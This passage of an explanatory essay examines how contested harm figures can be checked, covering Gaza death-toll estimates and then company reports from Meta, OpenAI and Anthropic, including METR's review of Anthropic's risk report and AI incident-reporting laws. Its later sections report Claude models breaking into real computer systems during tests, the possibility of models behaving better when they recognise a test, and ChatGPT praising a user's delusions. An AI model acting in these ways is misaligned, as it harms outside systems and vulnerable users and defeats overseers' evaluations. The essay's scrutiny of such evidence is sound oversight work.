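Those two lists probably also overlap less than independent lists would. The ministry created the online form to find deaths that hospitals had missed, and a family whose relative was already in the hospital records had less reason to fill it in. Too little overlap makes the estimate too high. Jamaluddine and colleagues tried to allow for this by averaging several models of how the lists might depend on one another. The intervals from plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

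The survey doesn't have this problem because it used none of the ministry's lists. But its respondents may include families who had filled in the form or posted an obituary, so a family that wrongly believed a relative was dead could cause the same error in both studies.

Airwars made a simpler check early in the war and found that 75% of the names Palestinians had reported publicly were also on the ministry's list (AFP, 2024). The ministry is probably more likely to record people whose families post about them online, so the list's true coverage may have been lower. The same analysis found that the ministry's figures became less accurate as the war damaged the health system.

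All these checks suggest that the list's main fault is missing names, not false entries. Common Dreams' *Israeli Analysis Affirms Gaza Health Ministry’s Official Palestinian Death Count* quotes an Israeli expert who put the discrepancies at "around 1%," which would be about 700 errors on a list of 70,000 names. The list was missing 26,000 people in January 2025, by the survey's estimate.

### The case against the survey

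In June 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, published a reanalysis of the survey's public data as a letter in *The Lancet Global Health*, which had also published the survey. They question whether the sample represents Gaza's population and whether the survey counted some deaths twice, according to *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, a release from DellaPergola's university on AlphaGalileo.

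Their most serious evidence concerns two of the ten interview teams. One team, Gaza9, did 8% of the interviews but recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, about four times as many per household as the other teams. Zlochin, writing in The Jewish Chronicle, adds that the households Gaza9 interviewed averaged 3.7 people, and that 28% of the people in them were children. A second team, Gaza3, also found many deaths, and the households it interviewed averaged 2.8 people. The average household in Gaza has 5.5 people, and about half the population are children.

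Spagat and colleagues had reported the first team's result themselves. Excluding that team lowers their estimate to 64,100, with an interval from 54,100 to 74,100. They explain that three of the team's sampling points were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and five were in heavily attacked areas. They also say the team's interviews went no differently when a supervisor was present. In a reply that Zlochin quotes, they say they noticed the anomalies early in the fieldwork and discussed them, and that the deaths may reflect a "genuine spatial concentration of violence."

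Zlochin objects that Gaza9 found deaths in 10 of 20 households in one place, while another team found none a few buildings away. This could happen if Gaza9 had surveyed a shelter for bereaved families, but that would not explain why its households were so small. Dropping both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, to just under 60,000. Zlochin argues that this puts the ministry's figure within the survey's margin of error.

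Dropping teams merely because they found many deaths would be wrong, since that guarantees a lower total. The unusual households are a better reason to drop them, because anyone could have identified those households without looking at the deaths. The two teams may have worked in unusual places or strayed from the sampling plan, and the data do not show which. Readers should therefore treat the estimate as less certain than its published interval suggests.

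The critics also used location data from the interviewers' devices and found that teams kept largely to main roads and sometimes worked outside their assigned areas, according to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*. As with the 2006 Iraq survey, this would bias the result only if families near those roads had suffered more or fewer deaths than others.

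DellaPergola had explained the concern about double counting a year earlier, when the survey was a preprint. *No, 100,000 Palestinians haven't died in Gaza* (DellaPergola, 2025) gives the example of a household of 12 that loses one member and then splits between two tents. Respondents in both tents could report the same death. Spagat (2025) replied that the survey asked about the original household, and that with about 400,000 households in Gaza, the chance of interviewing both parts of a split household was minuscule.

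This reply is incomplete because each tent has its own chance of selection, so the split can bias the result even if the sample never includes both. If each respondent lists all 12 original members, the survey records one death among 12 people, and the death rate is right as long as bereaved households split no more often than others. If each respondent lists only the people in the tent and the dead relative, one reports one death among seven people and the other reports one among six, which nearly doubles the rate.

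Both sides cite the survey's small households, which averaged 4.9 people, as evidence. DellaPergola thinks their size shows that households had split, while Spagat and colleagues think it shows that respondents did not add relatives from outside the household. A more informative figure is that respondents said only 137 of the survey's 9,729 people (1.4%) had moved elsewhere in Gaza. Either few households split, in which case double counting hardly matters, or some respondents left out living relatives who had moved away. More than 80% of Gaza's people had been forced to move at least once, so the second possibility is worth checking. Interviewers could return to a few hundred households and ask again for everyone who lived there before the war.

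DellaPergola's weakest argument concerns prisoners. The preprint estimated that Israel held 9,000 Gazans, while another source gave 3,436. He concluded that the estimate of all deaths should shrink in the same proportion, to about 34,000, far fewer than the ministry had already listed by name. Spagat replied that some families may believe or hope that a dead relative is in prison, which would make the survey's death toll too low. The mismatch is a reason to doubt some of the survey's answers, but we can't tell from it whether the death estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

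### What Israeli officials confirmed

On 29 January 2026, senior military officials told Israeli journalists that the war had killed around 70,000 Gazans, not counting the missing. *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* (Ayyub, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that the army was still working out how many of the dead were "terrorists." The army then stated that the published details "do not reflect official" data. The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) reports that army spokesman Nadav Shoshani denied that the army had accepted the Gaza health ministry's figures. ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza* reports that a spokesperson did not answer when CNN asked whether the army had its own data on the number of Palestinians killed.

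Unnamed officials gave the figure, and the army declined to endorse it. Headlines that Israel had confirmed the toll therefore went too far, but the army didn't offer a different number in its statement. The officials were describing the war up to January 2026, when the ministry's total was about 71,700. Their figure supports the ministry's count but not the survey's finding that the count was much too low.

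Two former commanders had already cited similar numbers. In a leaked recording, the former intelligence chief Aharon Haliva spoke of 50,000 dead, and the former chief of staff Herzi Halevi said that the war had killed or injured more than 200,000 people. Both may have been repeating the ministry's figures. The 70,000 figure may also have come from the ministry, and it would be strong evidence only if the army had checked the names itself, which it could do because Israel has Gaza's population register.

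### How many were civilians

Agreement on 70,000 deaths would not settle how many of the dead were civilians, since neither the ministry nor the survey recorded who was a fighter. The estimates below come from Epstein. The last two columns show the ministry's figure and the survey's figure minus each estimate.

| Source | Date | Fighters killed | Civilians if 49,090 people died | Civilians if 75,200 people died |
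|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, from detailed Israeli army reports; incomplete | October 2024 | 8,500 | different date | different date |
| US intelligence | January 2025 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 34,000 to 39,000 | 60,000 to 65,000 |
| Halevi, then chief of staff | January 2025 | nearly 20,000 | 29,000 | 55,000 |
| Israeli think tank, citing the army | early 2025 | 23,000 | 26,000 | 52,000 |

The subtraction is rough because some dead fighters are missing from the ministry's list, and media reports often leave unclear whether an Israeli figure covers every armed group and whether it includes fighters who died inside Israel. The army has intelligence files and captured personnel records that outsiders cannot see, but it also has a stake in reporting a high number of dead fighters.

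Israeli estimates of dead fighters can be checked against the number of men killed. The ministry's list had about 22,600 men aged 18 to 64 for the period to January 2025. If Israel had killed 20,000 fighters and all were men of that age on the list, 89% of those men would have been fighters. An estimate of 23,000 fighters would exceed the number of men. Using the survey's figure of 32,900 men, 20,000 fighters would be 61% of the men killed. High Israeli estimates are therefore easier to believe if the total toll is well above the ministry's.

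Comparing deaths among men and women narrows the range a little. In the survey, 16,300 more men than women aged 18 to 64 died by violence. If the war was at least as dangerous for civilian men as for civilian women, then at most 16,300 of the dead were fighters, not counting teenagers and the missing. The sampling error is up to about 7,000 either way, so the survey cannot rule out 20,000, but it fits the American estimate better.

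The disagreement has continued since the ceasefire. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* puts the number of fighters killed in the nine months after it began at about 420, at least half of all Gazans killed in that time.

### How many died indirectly

The survey is the best evidence on indirect deaths up to January 2025. It estimated 16,300 nonviolent deaths. Based on population projections, about 7,700 people would have died in that time without a war, which leaves 8,540 excess deaths (interval 4,540 to 12,500). That is about one indirect death for every nine violent ones.

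Some public claims were far higher. The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims* quotes a July 2024 letter in *The Lancet* that called a toll of up to 186,000 or more "not implausible." The letter assumed four indirect deaths for each violent one. If that ratio had held by January 2025, the survey's interviewers should have heard of roughly 1,200 nonviolent deaths, but they heard of 64.

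The low ratio may not hold for the whole war. The interviewers could not reach the north, where aid was scarcest, and they finished months before a UN-backed monitoring body declared famine in Gaza City in August 2025. The ministry began collecting reports of indirect deaths from families only in April 2025. Adding the survey's 8,540 to a later ministry total would therefore combine figures that cover different periods and use different definitions.

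### Findings against a source's interest

A source's admission against its interest is useful only if outsiders can tell what the source is admitting and how it knows. The Israeli officials' figure of 70,000 deaths attracted the most attention, but they gave it anonymously and may have taken it from Gaza's health ministry. Conceding the total could also help them shift the argument to how many of the dead were fighters.

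The ministry's removals are better evidence, because each one lowers its toll and anyone can look up the name. They don't prove that every remaining entry is right, but a ministry that only wanted a high number would have had little reason to exclude a cancer patient whose treatment the war had stopped.

Spagat and colleagues also reported results that weaken the case for a very high toll, including the low number of indirect deaths and the estimate without Gaza9. Before the journal published the survey, Spagat had publicly called the ministry's lists credible but incomplete, so finding them incomplete suited him. Publishing the data let his critics test that finding.

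The critics' recalculation supports the ministry's count more than they acknowledge, because even without the two teams, the survey's estimate is about 10,000 deaths above the ministry's figure. The critics have given good reasons to doubt that the ministry missed a third of violent deaths, but their recalculation provides no evidence that it exaggerated the number.

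## Testing a company's harm figures against outside evidence

Gaza's health ministry published the names of the dead, so outsiders could check its list for mistakes. A company that reports on harmful posts or conversations usually publishes only a percentage and keeps the cases private. Critics can compare that percentage with surveys, court documents, incident reports and tests, but these rarely measure the same thing, so critics first have to work out how much of any gap comes from differences in definition.

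### Meta: harmful views and harmed users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly reports how much content on its platforms breaks its rules. Like Pinterest, it measures this as a share of views. According to Social Media Today, Meta has said that only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contain hate speech. In a lawsuit, US states contrasted this with an internal Meta survey in which an average of 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

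Both figures can be right. If hateful posts were spread evenly across users' feeds, then:

share of users who see at least one = 1 − (1 − prevalence)^(posts viewed)

If hateful posts were spread randomly across feeds at a prevalence of 0.1%, a user who views 214 posts would have a 19.3% chance of seeing hate speech, and a user who views 1,000 would have a 63% chance. But hateful posts cluster in some feeds, which lowers the share of users who see any. Survey respondents also use their own idea of hate speech instead of Meta's rules, which can raise the share who report seeing it.

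A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the surveys don't really measure prevalence. That is correct by the company's definition, which is the share of views, but a parent who wants to know how likely a child is to run into abuse needs the share of users who encounter it.

Arturo Bejar, who led user safety at Facebook until 2015 and later advised Instagram, made results from a second internal survey public in 2023. The survey asked roughly 238,000 users about their experiences over the previous week, according to The Record. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) gives the initial results for users aged 13 to 15. Of these users, 21.8% said they had been the target of bullying, 39.4% said they had compared themselves unfavorably with others, and 24.4% said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Meta's researchers later lowered the figure for unwanted advances to 13%,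 which is still very high, but the correction is large enough that the other two initial results should be treated with caution.

The meaning of a survey figure also depends on the question's wording. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* quotes one of the survey's questions: "Have you ever felt worse about yourself because of other people's posts on Instagram?" Of those who answered, 19.2% said yes, and the survey then asked them how often this had happened in the previous seven days. The 19.2% figure covers a user's whole time on Instagram, so quoting it as a weekly rate would be wrong.

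The survey and the prevalence figure would still differ even if moderation were more accurate. Bejar writes that well over 90% of the problems users reported before 2015 broke no company rule. The content looked harmless to outside observers in half the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense. A message can be frightening because of who sent it or what happened at school that day, and a labeler who sees only the text will miss this context.

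Complaints reveal even less. By Bejar's account, 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience in a given week, but only 1% of them reported it, and only 2% of those reports got the content taken down. For every 100,000 users, that is 51,000 with a bad experience, 510 reports and about 10 takedowns.

Bejar is a critic of Meta and has a cause to advance, although he told the Senate that he had nothing to sell and would work for regulators without pay. His figures are credible mainly because Meta's own researchers produced them, even though Meta had a stake in a low number.

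### Evidence from court and from an independent survey

Bejar also testified early in the trial of four states' case against Meta in Oakland, California, in August 2026. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony about Instagram's attitude to users under 13, whom Meta's rules do not allow. If he is right, surveys that rely on declared ages would not properly measure harm to those children, because they have to give a false age to join.

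Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety. Both sides had a lot at stake. *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram* (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026) puts the possible penalties at $193 billion to $1.4 trillion, which Meta called "outlandish."

Court documents that emerged in October 2026 show how a company's stake in a count can affect it before anyone collects data. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2026) describes them in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* Meta's researchers wanted to follow young people's mental health over several years with the University of Chicago, and complained that company lawyers were trying to block or redesign the study. They asked whether the lawyers would approve it if it covered only positive outcomes, or if it left out Facebook and Instagram. Such a study would find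 no harm even if every answer were honest and correctly recorded.

The messages are the employees' own words, written when they apparently expected legal privilege to keep them private. This makes them much stronger evidence of the lawyers' aims than a critic's guess, even though O'Connor was already worried about tech companies' influence on research and litigants choose which documents to fight for. The messages don't show how much harm the blocked study would have found.

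An independent survey removes the company's control over the questions. Teams at New York University and Stanford are building one that asks US teenagers about the same list of harms on each platform. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) explains that it builds on the internal survey that Bejar brought to light. Jonathan Haidt thinks social media is a leading cause of teenagers' mental health problems and wants to keep under-16s off it. Jeff Hancock considers it one of many causes and also sees benefits. Because the two disagree, readers have less reason to suspect that one side's view shaped the questions.

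The survey still depends on what teenagers remember and are willing to report. It can compare platforms and track changes if the wording stays the same, but it can't show which posts or messages a respondent saw. Only the companies can match the answers to their logs.

### A looser rule and a campaign group's count

In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking program, loosened its hate speech rules and stopped searching proactively for some violations. It disclosed all three changes, so the redefinition was public. A post that the new rules permit no longer counts toward prevalence, even if users see it as often as before. Weaker enforcement pushes prevalence up because content that still breaks the rules stays online longer.

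In Meta's own report for the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment rose only slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08%.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, found a much larger increase. It assessed almost 8 million Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress before and after the change. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that abuse tripled, while the summary above the article says that hateful comments quadrupled. The center's own headline applied the fourfold rise to violent threats. These are three different categories, so a reader who repeats one of the multiples needs to know which category it describes.

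The center's count and Meta's figure could both be accurate. Comments to a few hundred politicians make up a tiny share of what people view on Facebook, so abuse in those comments could triple with little effect on overall prevalence. The center also applied one standard to both periods, whereas Meta's later figures follow its new rules.

The center gains from a high count, and its result depends on a classifier because nobody could read 8 million comments by hand. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, they would not create a rise, and could make a real one look smaller. Suppose abuse went from 0.5% to 2% of comments, and the classifier caught all of it but also marked 1% of harmless comments as abuse. The measured rate would go from about 1.5% to 3%, so a fourfold rise would look like a twofold one. The classifier could create a false rise if it flagged a larger share of harmless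 comments after the change, for example because people began arguing about subjects whose vocabulary it mistakes for abuse.

Even a perfect classifier couldn't show that Meta's decision caused the rise, since a new president took office in the same month. Running the same classifier on comments to the same politicians on a platform that kept its rules would help separate the two causes. Outsiders could also check a few hundred comments from each period by hand.

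### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of a crisis, which AI developers had rarely done. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes written guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that define the signs of distress and set out good and bad responses. Software uses the guides to find relevant conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the model's responses or advised on the approach.

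The number of people below is based on an assumed 800 million weekly users. That figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, and Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used it for the same purpose.

| Sign | Users in a week | Messages | People implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
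| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, and that finding enough of the real cases means accepting some false positives. It published neither the system's sensitivity nor its false positive rate, and at this prevalence either could greatly change the estimate. Suppose the 0.07% is an uncorrected rate. If the system caught half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, the true number of people with signs of psychosis or mania would be about 1.1 million. If it caught 80% and wrongly marked 0.05% of other users, the true number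 would be about 200,000.

ChatGPT did not necessarily harm any of these people. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and it may have given some of them good advice. Windows Central made a different mistake when it described the 560,000 as people seeking mental health help from the chatbot, since someone in a manic episode may be asking about a business plan.

To count harm, readers would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI gave only the improvement:

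| Subject | Fall in bad responses in real use | Fall in automated tests | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated figures can be calculated from the published pass rates. For psychosis and mania, the share of passing answers rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting point for the 65% fall in real use, so bad responses could have gone from 20% of difficult conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

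Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed in every row. This may be partly because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the tests compared it with an earlier version of GPT-5. But OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so the automated tests would miss any kind of bad answer the taxonomies leave out. The clinicians could notice such answers, although they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses, and many of the clinicians belonged to a network OpenAI had built.

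Critics have asked for evidence they can check. MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026) quotes the psychiatrist John Torous, who called the safeguards "a black box." It also describes a study in which no tested version of ChatGPT responded reliably to psychotic content. In one case, ChatGPT praised the "weighty calling" of a user who claimed to have been appointed by a "cosmic council." A study like this can show that failures still happen, but not how common they are among ordinary users.

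Outside tests also give companies a stake in the results. According to MINT Research, Spring Health, a mental health company valued at over $3 billion, released an open benchmark for how chatbots handle suicide risk. A startup that claimed the top score raised $14.3 million. Open tests let others repeat the scoring, but developers can also see exactly what to train for.

### METR's review of Anthropic

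A company can't count cases of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so it publishes a judgment of the risk. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the earlier rating was "very low" and that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, both admissions against its interest.

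METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

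The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusion, but they couldn't check that evidence against the company's logs or look for cases the report had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but didn't change any conclusions.

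METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March 2026, when it questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests on an earlier model, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same possibility among its limitations. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. That review is useful for finding mistakes but can't count as an outside opinion.

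In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also saw extensive private data for a November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. That may well be the real reason, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

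*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, works only as long as Anthropic allows it to, and has staff with close social ties to AI companies. METR discloses those ties, and they are a good reason to want a second evaluator with the same access. But they don't explain why METR published conclusions that Anthropic would not have wanted.

Anthropic found an incident missing from its count because an outside organization needed the data. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but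 missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four is weak evidence of high sensitivity, since the lower 95% confidence limit is 47% (0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47). Claude was also judging Claude's behavior. Hiding a few staged incidents among the transcripts and using another company's model as a second reviewer would make a better test.

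### How the law decides what is an incident

Reporting laws can force a company to disclose a case, but the total number disclosed depends on the threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the largest general-purpose models since August 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
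|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises such a risk | An incident that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
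| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
| Who can check | The office, which also accepts reports from the public; the reports are exempt from public records requests | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Public total | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in January 2027 | None required |

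Suppose the example chatbot runs on a model that both laws cover, and a user dies after following its advice on a dose. Under the EU definition, this is a serious incident if the advice directly or indirectly led to the death. It would not count in California, where the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. Sixty such deaths in separate conversations would not count either, because each would be a separate incident.

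California chose a high threshold because the law is about catastrophes, which is a legitimate purpose. But a company could truthfully say it had reported no critical safety incidents in a year when its chatbot had thousands of harmful conversations. Claude's four break-ins would probably fall below the threshold too, unless somebody was hurt.

The EU's broader definition leaves more to the company's judgment. The company has to decide whether a conversation contributed to a death, often without knowing the user's medical history, and it has a stake in answering no. Regulators can test the model, but testing won't reveal a death that nobody reported.

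California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never looks for incidents has none to report. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Regulators should ask companies how many conversations they searched, how they searched them, and how many incidents they found. Neither law had required a public total by December 2026, so there is no official figure yet to compare with the companies' own.

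### Comparing sources for one chatbot

Suppose the chatbot's 1,000,000 monthly conversations come from 100,000 users. The company's labelers mark 1,699 conversations as harmful, or 0.17%. In an independent survey, 3% of users say the chatbot gave them harmful advice that month, which implies 3,000 people.

Part of the gap between 0.17% and 3% arises because the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of users. The marked conversations involve at most 1,699 people, or 1.7% of users, so the difference in units can't account for at least 1,301 of the people in the survey's estimate. Those people may define harm more broadly than the company does, remember an older conversation, or have had a harmful conversation that the labelers missed.

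The survey team can ask respondents who reported harm to share the conversations they had in mind, and outside experts can then apply the company's written rule to them. If most of the conversations break the rule, the labelers are missing harm. If few do, the company and its users disagree about what counts as harm. The people who agree to share may not be typical, so the team should also report how many refused.

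| Source | Sees | Misses | Who gains from which number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Every conversation, and what the model was doing at the time | What users did afterward; harm outside the written rule | The company, from a low count |
| User survey | Experiences that break no rule, including those nobody reported | Users who don't answer, have forgotten or have died; the exact wording of the advice | A company that writes the questions, from a low count; a campaign group, from a high one |
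| Complaints | Cases serious or annoying enough to report, with details | Most harm, especially when users don't recognize it or can't find the form | The company, from few complaints; groups that collect them, from many |
| Outside tests | How the chatbot answers the same difficult requests over time | How common such requests are; failures nobody thought to test | Testers who want attention or sell safety products, usually from failures; a developer that trains for the test, from a good score |
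| Courts | Internal documents and sworn testimony that no other outsider can obtain | Harm that never leads to a lawsuit; sealed or settled cases | Plaintiffs, from a high count; the company, from a low one |
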